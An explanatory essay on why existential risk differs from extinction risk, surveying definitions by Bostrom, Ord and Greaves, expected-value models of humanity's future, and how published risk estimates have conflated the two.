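# Existential risk is not extinction risk: survival curves and catastrophes that humanity outlives

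## Existential risk, extinction and curves of future value

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of the value, or potential value, of humanity's future, and existential risk is the risk of such an event. Human extinction is the most familiar example, and people often write "existential risk" when they mean only the risk of extinction. But a catastrophe can also ruin the future and leave people alive. Civilisation might collapse and never recover, or a tyranny that nobody can ever remove might take power. Anyone who estimates the chance of a catastrophe this century, or the value of making one slightly less likely, has to decide which of these events to count.

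Suppose humanity faces a 20 percent chance of disaster this century and, if it escapes, has a long and good future. The disaster might kill everyone. Or a few thousand people might survive, and their descendants might live at subsistence level for a million years and never rebuild. Or perhaps hardly anyone dies, but a cruel regime takes permanent control of the whole world.

An "80 percent chance of survival" means different things depending on the disaster. If the disaster kills everyone, 80 percent is both the chance that people are still alive afterwards and the chance that the good future is still open. If a remnant lives on, the chance that humanity survives in the ordinary sense is close to 100 percent, and only the good future has a chance of 80 percent. The same is true under the cruel regime, whose subjects may also have lives so bad that their survival is no comfort. A forecaster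 who speaks of 80 percent survival in the remnant or regime case must mean the survival of something other than people, usually humanity's potential, which is the range of good futures still open to it.

### What Bostrom and Ord mean by existential risk

The definition of existential risk has included loss of potential from early on. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached this definition by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and how badly. A risk is "endurable" if its victims can recover or find ways of coping, and "terminal" if it annihilates them or cripples them irreversibly. His examples of terminal outcomes for a single person are death, severe and permanent brain injury, and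 a life sentence in prison, so the category includes people who go on living. Existential risks are the terminal risks that threaten humankind as a whole. Because the damage must be permanent, Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as endurable, horrible as it would be, since humanity could eventually recover.

Bostrom (2012) revised the wording in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which *Global Policy* printed in 2013. An existential risk is now one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or that threatens "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The idea of prematurity is new, and there is a good reason for it. The heat death of the universe would end humanity even if everything went as well as physics allows, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, her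 survey of rival definitions. The word "desirable" is also new and ties potential to some standard of value, so growth or technical power alone does not qualify.

The 2012 paper divides existential risks into four classes, one of which is human extinction. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, Bostrom's term for having nearly the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismal and cannot be fixed. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them. Bostrom remarked that most earlier discussion had dealt only with extinction, although he judged the other classes comparably serious.

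In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk that threatens this. Convergence Analysis, a research group that compared the definitions, quotes his explanation that a permanent collapse still counts if it leaves room for some minor kinds of flourishing or a remote chance of recovery. He leaves the threshold vague. In a passage reproduced in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, he writes that "humanity" is not meant to exclude other animals, the environment or the successors of *Homo sapiens*.

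Ord sorts existential catastrophes by what becomes locked in, meaning extremely hard to leave once humanity has entered it:

- **Extinction** is a world without humans.
- **Unrecoverable collapse** is a world without civilisation. Ord's illustration, in an interview with Andy Fitch, is a ruined environment that reduces people for ever to foraging.
- **Unrecoverable dystopia** is a world that keeps its civilisation in a terrible form, "with little or no value". In the same interview he describes "a world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime.

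These match the three disasters above, though not exactly. "Little or no value" fits a drab or pointless civilisation, but a regime under which most lives are worse than no life at all would have negative value. Dystopias don't have to be cruel, though. Convergence Analysis lists some of Ord's gentler examples, including a world in which people deliberately replace themselves with machines that can't feel, without realising how much less valuable the machines are.

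Under these definitions, a catastrophe also happens at the moment humanity's potential is lost, which may be long before anyone suffers or even notices. Ord compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer that day, but the choice may already have determined their prospects. So he dates a climate catastrophe to the point of no return.

### Expected value

Weighing these prospects against one another takes a rule for combining how good an outcome is with how likely it is. The standard rule is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. Give the good future a value of 100, in arbitrary units, and extinction a value of 0. With a 20 percent chance of extinction, the expected value of the future is

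0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80.

The sum changes if another disaster takes the place of extinction. If the remnant's million years are worth 1 unit in all, the sum is 80.2 instead of 80, which hardly matters. If the regime's rule is worth −50, the sum drops to 70. The chance of existential catastrophe is 20 percent in all three cases. So the probability alone is enough to value the future when the catastrophe leaves nothing behind, and nearly enough when it leaves very little, but relying on it can be badly misleading when what follows is terrible.

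Tiny changes in existential risk attract so much attention because the number of future lives at stake may be enormous. Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time, which makes room for at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth 100 million lives in expectation. This is his most conservative estimate, since it ignores both settlement in space and minds that run on computers. The calculation assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference when a life takes place. It also counts the value of all 10¹⁶ lives as lost in the catastrophe. This is right for extinction, but applying it to a collapse or a dystopia requires the further assumption that what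 remains has close to zero value.

### The trajectory of humanity

A single figure such as 100 hides how the value of a future comes about: a short, splendid future and a long, modest one could both earn it. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, draws the future as a curve instead. Time t runs along the horizontal axis in years, with the present at t = 0. The height of the curve, v(t), is the value that humanity realises per year at time t. For a classical utilitarian, who cares only about happiness and suffering, this height is the total happiness at that time minus the total suffering. The curve stops at τ, the end of humanity's future, so that τ is also how long the future lasts. The total value V is the area under the curve:

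V = ∫₀^τ v(t) dt = v̄τ,

where v̄ is the average height. A rectangle τ wide and v̄ high has the same area as the curve, however jagged the curve may be. Doubling the duration doubles V if the average stays the same, and so does doubling the average if the duration stays the same.

Both the length of the future and its average value could be very large. Humanity is about 300,000 years old, and a typical species lasts roughly a million years. The Earth should remain habitable for about a billion more, and descendants who reached other stars could last at least a thousand times as long as that. Ord thinks average value could rise because societies could become fairer and because people's best experiences are so much better than their ordinary ones. He also cites the Milky Way's more than 100 billion planets, though he grants that philosophers disagree about how much a larger population adds.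 He compares the whole future with the coming century by multiplying v̄/v₀, the ratio of average value to present value, by τ/100, the number of centuries to come. A million further years no better than today would be worth 10,000 such centuries. If they were ten times better on average, they would be worth 100,000.

On this graph, extinction ends the curve. The remnant's curve continues for a million years, as long as a typical species lasts, but stays just above the axis. If the good future would also have lasted a million years, a total of 1 against 100 means that the remnant's curve is on average a hundredth as high. The regime's curve runs below the axis, where area counts as negative, so every further century of its rule makes V smaller. Extinction destroys value by shortening τ, whereas under the remnant and the regime v̄ collapses or turns negative while τ stays long.

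The area under the curve can represent value only on certain assumptions. One is that value is at least roughly a quantity that can be added up. Another is that each piece of value belongs to a particular time, so the total is the sum of the value at each time. Many moral views meet both conditions. Examples include the total view, which adds up everybody's wellbeing, and the critical-level view, on which a life adds value only to the extent that it rises above some set level. Another takes the average wellbeing at each moment and adds up those averages over time. The height of the curve can include art, knowledge or the state of the environment, and can be lower when people at a given time are very unequal.

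A view that judges the future by the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live does not fit the framework. Suppose each member of a generation has a wellbeing of 5. The generation raises the all-time average if all earlier people had 3, and lowers it if they had 8. It therefore has no fixed value that could set the height of the curve at that time. For the same reason, Ord rules out a view on which each additional person counts for less the more people there are across all of history. The assumption also seems to exclude the view that a history which climbs from misery to happiness is better than the same history in reverse, since the two curves enclose equal areas. The framework also does not cover parts of morality that are not about value. For example, it neither supports nor contradicts the belief that enslaving people breaks a rule that no amount of value can override.

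Ord considers only futures of finite length, which keeps the totals from becoming infinite. He also does not discount, so a unit of value half a million years from now counts as much as a unit today. Economists often discount future money because money earns interest and because richer people get less out of each extra dollar, but neither reason applies to value itself. Ord also rejects a bare preference for having good things sooner, as most moral philosophers do when the good things go to other people. Another reason to discount is that later years may never come. Ord leaves this out of the curve, which shows what happens in one particular outcome. The chance of getting that far has to be included separately, for instance through a survival curve, which gives the probability of having lasted to each future time.

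### The exchange of July 2023

For existential risk, the chapter uses a deliberately simple model. Ord assumes that any catastrophe strikes at the very start and that everything after it has zero value. He adds in a note that the results would not change much if a tenth of V remained, which he takes to be about the most that could remain in an existential catastrophe. In his example, near-term existential risk is 20 percent, which he equates with "an 80 percent chance of survival". An action that raises this chance by one percentage point multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, or 1.0125.

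Ord (2023) presented the work on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, in a post of 17 July that shared the chapter's title, *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. The chapter was due to appear in *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection about the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, which Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) edited and Oxford University Press published on 2 September 2025. Commenting on the example in Ord's post, the philosopher William MacAskill wrote that existential risk is easy to conflate with extinction risk and that Ord had slipped into doing so himself. MacAskill argued that 20 percentage points of existential risk do not entail an 80 percent chance of survival, because a catastrophe need not kill everyone. Ord replied that he had meant an 80 percent chance of humanity's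 potential surviving the threat. This explains the 80 percent but leaves open how to value the other 20 percent, in which people may live on for a very long time.

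## Why extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for existential catastrophe

Ord's answer to MacAskill makes sense only if humanity can lose its potential while people live on. His definition and Bostrom's both allow for this, but neither is precise about what humanity has lost when nobody has died. Greaves later published a survey of definitions in the philosophy journal *The Monist*, in which she tests a series of candidates against awkward cases. She begins with the simplest, extinction, and finds that humanity can go extinct without an existential catastrophe and can also survive one.

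### Extinctions that need not be catastrophes

Whether human extinction is an existential catastrophe depends on the future that would otherwise have followed. Defining existential catastrophe as extinction would include the eventual end that physics makes unavoidable, which Bostrom excludes with the word "premature". Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* notes a similar exception in Ord's book, for a humanity that dies out after fulfilling its long-term potential.

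*Homo sapiens* could also go extinct without a catastrophe by evolving into a new species, since every generation might live out its life in the ordinary way. Greaves argues that a takeover by genetically enhanced people, artificial intelligence or a rival species need not be a catastrophe either, from an impartial point of view, provided the replacements have the traits that made humans matter so much. She names sentience, because humans have a greater capacity for wellbeing than most other animals, and intelligence, because only humans have built technology that supports huge populations and might one day let them settle other planets. In a footnote, she adds that even an AI that felt nothing could replace humanity without an existential catastrophe if it went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

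So the definition should refer to intelligent, sentient life, but it also has to specify which life counts. If people had already founded thriving settlements on other planets, the loss of all life on Earth would not end their future. Including intelligent life anywhere in the universe would be too broad, because humanity's extinction would then not count if an unrelated alien civilisation survived in a distant galaxy. Greaves therefore arrives at "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". This is about as good as an extinction definition can get, but it still leaves out many outcomes that people who study existential risk worry about.

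### Catastrophes that people live through

Greaves gives three examples. In one, advanced civilisation never recovers from a nuclear war or pandemic. In another, new technology allows a tyranny to rule the world permanently. These two closely resemble the remnant and the cruel regime in the opening examples. In the third, extreme climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support, without making extinction come any sooner.

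The climate case is the least familiar, and it shows how much can depend on one's theory of value. Suppose the Earth could have supported ten billion people at a time but can now support only a hundred million, whose lives are just as good. On the total view, 99 percent of the future's value is lost, while on a view that takes the average wellbeing at each moment, none is. Greaves mainly has in mind losses of total wellbeing, though she allows that a big enough loss of another kind of value could also count as an existential catastrophe.

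In two of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk, permanent stagnation and flawed realisation, people or their successors survive. Permanent stagnation includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, as in Greaves's first example. It also includes a civilisation that keeps collapsing and rebuilding, and one that never collapses but levels off far below technological maturity. The totalitarian regime Greaves describes could fall into either class. It is permanent stagnation if the rulers freeze technology to protect themselves, and flawed realisation if they let technology reach maturity under their control.

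Stagnation needn't look like a disaster. In a passage quoted by Convergence Analysis, Ord writes that locking in the present state of the world would be an existential catastrophe if humanity's potential greatly exceeds it, and gives the example of permanently abandoning further technological progress. Some of these losses might not even qualify as global catastrophes. The online post *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* takes its benchmark from a 2008 book edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, in which 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage is enough for a global catastrophe. A society could, without any extra deaths, slide into a dystopia that most of its members want.

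Even when a bad future ends in extinction, defining existential catastrophe as extinction can pick out the wrong event as the catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that nobody can escape. It rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano fills the sky with ash, farming fails for decades and everyone starves. An extinction definition counts the eruption as the catastrophe, even though most of the damage was done when the regime took over, and something else would have ended humanity if the volcano hadn't.

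### Judging by what actually happens

The obvious fix is to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value as the amount that would disappear if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Because this is a difference in value, it can be measured without deciding which outcomes have a value of exactly zero. It also leaves out anything that doesn't depend on humanity, such as the pleasures of aliens nobody has met.

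This definition is *ex post*, meaning that whether an event qualifies depends on how history turns out. It handles collapse, tyranny and a shrunken population well, but nobody can be sure at the time whether an event qualifies. Suppose a dictatorship takes over the world and has a 99 percent chance of lasting until humanity dies out. Greaves calls this case "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". The takeover was an existential catastrophe if the regime lasts, but not if rebels bring it down after twenty years. On the day of the takeover, people can say only that an existential catastrophe has probably happened.

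The definition also counts some seemingly harmless events as existential catastrophes. Suppose you help a stranger across the road. The small delay changes whom the stranger meets and which children are later born, and one of those children founds a permanent world tyranny. Your help caused the loss of most of the future's value, so by this definition it was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this implication a little strange but not absurd. It isn't a reason to stop helping people across roads, since refusing to help was just as likely to lead to tyranny by some other unforeseeable route.

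Counting only the harm contained in the event itself, as the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami includes the deaths it caused, would exclude the road crossing. Greaves rejects this restriction because it would also exclude the standard examples of existential catastrophe. A totalitarian takeover may involve little bloodshed, and most of what is lost in an extinction would have come long after the last deaths. It is better to require that the event lead to the loss in a reasonably predictable way. But once the definition depends on prediction, it is simpler to define the catastrophe by its effect on humanity's prospects.

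### Judging by the prospects

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as any event that wipes out most, or at least a large part, of the future's expected value. The definition is *ex ante* (before the event) because it depends on how things can be expected to go rather than how they turn out. They were responding to a gap in Bostrom's definition, which requires the destruction of potential to be permanent. This causes a problem when a regime takes over and humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. If the takeover doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, the definition leaves out exactly the kind of event the concept is meant to cover. If it does count and humanity later escapes, then the loss wasn't permanent, as the definition requires it to be.

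Suppose, as before, that a good future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, and that the future has an expected value of 80 before the takeover. For simplicity, suppose the dictatorship's rule is also worth 0. After the takeover, there is a 1 percent chance of the good future and a 99 percent chance of an outcome worth 0, so the expected value is 1. The takeover has destroyed 79 of the 80 units of expected value, or almost 99 percent.

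Greaves turns this into a test. Let E be the expected value of the future as things stand, E_C its expected value if an event C happens, and E_X its expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

E − E_C > α(E − E_X),

where α is whatever fraction counts as large. She suggests 90 percent but would also accept 50. With α at 90 percent, the takeover qualifies because 79 is greater than 0.9 × 80 = 72. The choice of α can decide the matter in milder cases. An event that lowers expected value from 80 to 35 passes the test at 50 percent and fails it at 90. Convergence Analysis prefers a high bar, and would have Ord's definition refer to the destruction of "the vast majority" of humanity's potential.

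The two approaches therefore disagree about a dictatorship that eventually falls. Its takeover was never an existential catastrophe if we judge by how things turned out, but it was one if we judge by expected value on the day it happened, even though a rebellion later succeeded. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the rebellion's success an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. Their definition also allows humanity to suffer more than one existential catastrophe. If the chance of escape disappears, expected value falls from 1 to 0, and humanity again loses nearly everything it had left, although this loss is tiny compared with the first.

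The disagreement matters less for efforts to reduce existential risk, because *risk* is about prospects on either definition. Making such a takeover less likely reduces existential risk whether the regime would have been an existential catastrophe for certain or with a probability of 99 percent. The disagreement matters more for a survival curve of humanity's potential. Under the before-the-event definition, the curve gives the chance that no catastrophe has struck by a given time, and humanity can still recover after one.

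Permanent stagnation fits this definition less well than tyranny does, because a slow levelling-off may not involve any *event*. If humanity never settles space, something has failed to happen, and Greaves thinks it natural to deny that such a failure is an event. An event that made settlement far less likely could still qualify.

### Bad news and bad events

Expected value depends on probabilities, and it isn't obvious whose probabilities to use. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, which measure how strongly the evidence available to someone at a given time supports each outcome. But then an existential catastrophe can't simply be defined as an event after which the available evidence points to a much worse future. That definition would exclude human extinction, since nobody would be left to have any evidence, and it would include the arrival of bad news, even if the news were about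 something that had happened years before.

She illustrates the second problem with a case called "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world with the help of powerful AI, and only its inner circle knows that nobody can ever remove it. Everyone else hopes for a successful revolt until the truth comes out. Intuitively, the takeover was the catastrophe, and the discovery only revealed how bad it was.

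Suppose that before the discovery, on the public's evidence, the regime has a 10 percent chance of being permanent, and that the future is worth 100 if the regime can fall and 0 if it can't. The expected value is 90. The usual way to account for an event is to condition on it, which means discarding every possibility in which it doesn't happen and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. If the discovery happens only when the regime is permanent, conditioning on it leaves only worlds worth 0. Expected value falls from 90 to 0, so the discovery looks like an existential catastrophe.

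Greaves replaces conditioning with counterfactual imaging, which evaluates an event by what it would bring about. Imaging moves the probability of each possible world in which people don't discover permanence to worlds in which they do but the past is the same. Compelling evidence that the regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent, so the chance of permanence stays at 10 percent and expected value stays at 90. In some of the resulting worlds, the evidence is misleading. The same distinction between being evidence for an outcome and causing it divides philosophers over Newcomb's problem, in which a certain choice is evidence that you are about to become rich but doesn't make you rich.

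The takeover itself counts as an existential catastrophe only if we describe it as a takeover by a regime that nobody can remove. If we say only that a dictatorship took power, the chance of recovery is still 90 percent, given the public's evidence.

The test gives an awkward result for catastrophes that people already know have happened. Suppose a permanent tyranny began in 2010 and everyone has known about it ever since. By 2023 the evidence already includes the takeover, so supposing that it happened changes nothing, and it fails the test. Greaves answers that an event's status depends on when it is evaluated. The takeover was an existential catastrophe, judged by the evidence people had before it happened.

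Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid this puzzle by using objective probabilities, which don't depend on anyone's evidence. These can't be the most fundamental physical chances, because if the laws of physics are deterministic, the actual future has a probability of 1 at every moment, and no event could ever lower expected value. The chances would have to come from a theory of larger things, such as politics. John F. Kennedy was talking about chances of this kind when he put the risk of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Greaves takes the idea seriously but doubts that anyone can say which level of theory is right.

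### Why loss of potential comes to much the same thing

Bostrom and Ord both write about humanity's potential, but neither says exactly how the futures still open to humanity determine how much potential it has. Ord deliberately leaves this open. Greaves considers three ways to specify it.

If potential means the value of the best future that remains possible, almost nothing could destroy it. After the dictatorship takes over, the best possible future is still the one in which rebels succeed and everything goes well, so a 1 percent chance of that future preserves as much potential as certainty would. Even extinction might leave potential intact, because a freak quantum fluctuation could put every atom of humanity back in place. Restricting the definition to realistic possibilities brings in probability, since that is what makes a possibility realistic. Once probabilities count, it is natural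 to weight each future by its own, which makes potential the expected value of the future.

Humanity's potential could also mean the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best course of action open to it. This sounds closer to what people mean when they say a gifted child has potential. Greaves rejects this reading on the grounds that many existential catastrophes are disasters precisely because people will *not* do the best thing. A world tyranny might end tomorrow if its rulers and soldiers all chose to end it, so on this reading it could barely reduce humanity's potential.

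Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, is equivalent to expected value, and that it would be less confusing to define existential catastrophe by expected value directly. She doesn't claim that the argument is conclusive, and the two ideas still seem to differ in at least one case. Convergence Analysis distinguishes an existential catastrophe from a future in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well. If some event made it almost certain that humanity would waste its opportunities, expected value would collapse, but someone who thinks of potential as an ability could say that humanity still had all of its potential and failed to use it.

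The definition Greaves finally prefers also requires the loss to be permanent. She supports this with a deliberately unrealistic case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all. They leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and by 2200 the world is back to normal. With enough victims, expected value falls by as much as it would in an extinction, yet the future after 2200 is unharmed. Requiring permanence excludes this case and keeps attention on disasters that make the whole future worse. But the requirement has to apply to the prospects at the time of the event. If it applied to what actually happened later, the dictatorship that falls after twenty years would be the same problem for Greaves's definition as it was for Bostrom's.

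### When extinction is a poor benchmark

In all these definitions, "a large fraction" means a large fraction of what extinction would destroy. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, anything at least nearly as bad as premature extinction. This definition works only if premature extinction is enormously bad, which some people doubt. According to The New York Review of Books, when Ord himself was younger, he "sometimes took comfort" in the idea that humanity's destruction might not be bad, since people who never exist can't suffer.

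Greaves describes several views on which extinction might not be an existential catastrophe. On person-affecting views, the value of an outcome depends on how it affects particular people, and it isn't clear that anyone is worse off for never having been born. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns thinks extinction is wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, and gives no weight to the births it would prevent. People who care far more about reducing suffering than about adding happiness may find little to regret in a future with no one in it. And some people believe that humans harm other animals so much that the world would be better off if humanity died out early, even if every creature's wellbeing counts equally.

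Greaves's test fails badly on such views. If extinction would make no difference to expected value, then E − E_X is zero and any loss, however small, counts as an existential catastrophe. Suppose instead that extinction would raise expected value by 20, so that E − E_X is −20. With α at 90 percent, the threshold for an existential catastrophe is −18. Even an event that changes nothing then counts, because its loss of 0 is greater than −18. An event that makes the future better by 10 also counts, since its loss is −10.

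People who think extinction isn't very bad may still need the concept of existential catastrophe. Greaves expects many of them to regard a totalitarian takeover made possible by technology as an existential catastrophe, even if they don't say the same about extinction, and a cruel enough regime may be worse than having no future at all. But they need a different benchmark. For people who think extinction is harmless because humans harm animals, Greaves suggests measuring the loss against the value of human lives alone. She leaves the other cases open because the right benchmark depends on why someone thinks extinction isn't very bad.

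### The word "existential"

Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint that "existential" is the wrong word when so many of these outcomes leave people in existence. Her main reply is that this is a reason to rename the broader concept, which would need a definition under any name. She keeps the word because it is already widely used. She also suggests that something does cease to exist, namely humanity's flourishing future. This second reply is weaker, because a future that hasn't happened yet doesn't exist in the way that people do, and almost any serious disappointment could be described as the end of some future.

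Keeping the term "existential risk" can confuse newcomers, who will naturally take it to mean a risk of no longer existing. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" when one means extinction, because everyone understands that term, and Convergence Analysis repeats the advice. Writers who follow it won't present extinction estimates as estimates of existential risk, but readers can still mistake an estimate of existential risk for one of extinction.

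### Whose values define the loss?

A deeper objection is that defining a catastrophe by the value it destroys requires first deciding what is valuable. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the study of existential risk has in this way tied itself to the values of a small and unrepresentative group. They call its outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to three beliefs: that technologically enhanced "posthuman" lives could be far better than present ones, that morality requires the greatest possible total of wellbeing, and that the far future should often decide what people do now. They point out that only 23.6 percent of philosophers in one survey identified with consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism.

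Their best example is a humanity that lives fairly and sustainably on Earth for the next billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's definition counts this as permanent stagnation, and therefore as an existential catastrophe, like extinction in a nuclear war. Many people would find that classification bizarre, and some would consider such a future a triumph.

Cremer and Kemp also object to vaguer definitions. Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first and work out what its potential is afterwards, in a period he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell which dangers threaten humanity's potential without some idea of what that potential is. If the definition leaves that idea unstated, researchers will fill it in with their own values, perhaps without noticing, and others will find it harder to object. Cremer and Kemp would rather separate the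 ethical questions of whether extinction is bad and which societies are good from the scientific study of how likely extinction and global catastrophes are.

The objection is stronger against Bostrom's reliance on technological maturity than against a definition based on expected value. For Cotton-Barratt and Ord, "value" is whatever people care about and want in the world. Someone who prizes equality above technology can apply the same definition and conclude that the billion sustainable years contain most of the value the future could have held. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* points out that someone who gives overwhelming weight to suffering might count any future as an existential catastrophe unless suffering has almost disappeared.

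A purely descriptive definition wouldn't remove these disagreements. Greaves observes that people would then agree about which events were existential catastrophes but still argue about how bad they were, and she sees no clear advantage in moving the argument there. For scientific work, she suggests using the value-laden concept to pick out the most worrying events, then studying each in more neutral terms. This is close to the separation that Cremer and Kemp want, though they accept that risk analysis will always be partly subjective. They suggest starting with dystopias that most theories of value would reject.

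A list of catastrophes that includes permanent tyranny depends on values, because the only reason to include it is that it would be terrible. But Cremer and Kemp are right that those values should be stated openly. Two forecasters could agree on the probability of every possible future and still report very different levels of existential risk, because one counts a billion years of comfortable stagnation as a catastrophe and the other doesn't.

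## What mixing up the two does to probability estimates

Ord's 80 percent is the chance that humanity's potential survives. The chance that people survive depends on how much of the remaining 20 percent comes from catastrophes that kill everyone.

Suppose that 8 of the 20 percentage points are extinction and the other 12 are a permanent collapse or a permanent tyranny. Then the probability that humanity still exists afterwards is 92 percent, but the probability that its potential is intact is only 80 percent. Given only that humanity survived, the chance that it had lost its potential would still be 12/92, or about 13 percent. The split is invented, and other splits fit Ord's figure equally well. If 19 of the points were extinction, the two probabilities would be 81 and 80 percent, and confusing them would hardly matter, but if only 1 were, they would be 99 and 80 percent.

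A forecaster who uses the 20 percent figure for existential risk as the probability of extinction overstates that probability by a factor of two and a half. Using the 8 percent figure for extinction as the total existential risk leaves out more than half of that risk.

The mistake can also distort decisions. Suppose refuges would halve the chance of extinction, from 8 percent to 4, but their occupants would never rebuild civilisation. Humanity's chance of avoiding extinction would rise to 96 percent, but its chance of a good future would stay at 80 percent, because the 4 points would move from extinction to collapse. To anyone using a single figure for "survival", the refuges would seem to raise the chance of a good future to 84 percent. A treaty that shifted 4 percentage points from permanent tyranny to a good future would raise that chance to 84 percent, but anyone tracking only extinction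 would see no benefit.

### How estimates of one risk became estimates of the other

Several published calculations confuse existential risk with extinction risk, and in one case readers can trace the numbers from source to source. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Some concern extinction, others concern the collapse of civilisation or a global catastrophe, and a few leave the severity open. Beard and colleagues deliberately used "existential risk" broadly because they were comparing methods, and they warned readers to keep the severity of each event in mind.

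Michael Aird then compiled a public spreadsheet of estimates in connection with his work for Convergence Analysis, taking many of them from that review. In his post introducing it, *Database of existential risk estimates*, he states that it also covers "similarly extreme outcomes".

*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, a June 2020 post about how quickly donors should spend their money, used the spreadsheet as part of its evidence. A donor who invests can give more later, but only if the money is still useful then. The greater the yearly chance that it becomes worthless, the sooner the donor should spend it. Extinction is one way this could happen, so the post's calculation required a yearly probability of extinction. The spreadsheet's estimates, excluding two that the post had already used, had a median of 0.13 percent and a mean of 0.20 percent.

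Aird objected that several of these weren't estimates of extinction. One was Ord's figure for total existential risk. Another was Martin Rees's estimate of the odds that present civilisation on Earth will last to the end of the century, and a third was a "global catastrophic risk" of 0.2 percent a year, which covers disasters that humanity might recover from. Ord's figure is one in six over a century, or about 0.18 percent a year if the rate is constant. If extinction made up 8 parts in 20 of that risk, as in the invented split, the yearly rate of extinction would be about 0.07 percent.

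Aird pointed out that estimates of extinction alone would make the discount rate too low if the donor ought to discount for every existential catastrophe. A follow-up post, *Reverse engineering the philanthropic discount rate*, lists "existential catastrophe" among the reasons to discount. Existential catastrophe is probably closer than extinction to what a donor needs to measure, but it still isn't quite right. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, yet money could stay useful for a very long time in a stagnant civilisation. Money could also become worthless in a collapse that ended after three centuries, which he would not count.

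The first post also makes an argument about the distant future that depends on the distinction. At a risk of 0.2 percent a year, humanity would have about 1 chance in 500 million of lasting another 10,000 years. The author finds this suspicious, given that humanity has already lasted about 200,000 years, and concludes that such a high rate probably can't continue. This is a sensible reason to doubt a persistently high risk of *extinction*, but a much weaker reason to doubt a high risk of existential catastrophe, because people could be alive in 10,000 years under a regime that had ended their prospects long before. The past 200,000 years without a permanent world tyranny aren't very reassuring either, since for nearly all of that time nobody had the means to rule the world.

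The same mistake appears in another post about discounting, *The discount rate is not zero*, which takes up Ord's suggestion of discounting for the "catastrophe rate". It equates one minus this yearly rate with humanity's probability of surviving the year, then discusses the rate as existential risk. The equation is correct for the survival of humanity's potential, but it is correct for the survival of humanity itself only if every catastrophe is an extinction.

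Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used both terms in its model for comparing charitable causes. The model divides the future into "risk eras", each with a fixed yearly probability of extinction, but a successful project is one that "reduces absolute existential risk by a factor between 0.001 and 0.05". As described, the project lowers existential risk, while civilisation's prospects depend on extinction risk. On the invented split, a project that cut existential risk from 20 percent to 18 might cut extinction risk from 8 percent to 6, or it might not change it at all.

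A reader who noticed the two terms also pointed out that benevolent AI might replace humans without a catastrophe, much as in Greaves's cases, before the model's third era ends about a thousand years from now. The reader guessed that "extinction" was supposed to mean the loss of whoever steers the future best. That definition would bring the two terms closer together, but someone would have to decide who steers the future best.

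### What the well-known estimates measure

Ord's estimate of one in six is the most widely quoted figure for existential risk. It covers all causes over the next hundred years and, given his definition, includes collapse and dystopia. It also allows for the efforts people are likely to make as the dangers grow, and Ord has said his estimates would have been substantially higher had he assumed business as usual. Beard and colleagues generally read the estimates in their review as making that assumption, so two forecasters could report different numbers for the same event without disagreeing about the dangers.

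The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, asked about extinction by 2100. The median forecast was 1 percent among superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, and 6 percent among experts on the various risks. The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, so a remnant of a few thousand people, like the one in the opening example, would count as extinct. The forecasting site Metaculus also has a question about human extinction before 2100.

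Ord's estimate of one in six is about seventeen times the superforecasters' 1 percent, partly because they disagree about the risk and partly because Ord includes collapses and dystopias that the tournament's extinction question excludes. How much of the gap comes from this difference in scope is unknown, so the ratio doesn't measure how much more pessimistic Ord is. A review by ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), *Extinction of the human species*, distinguishes extinction risk from existential risk.

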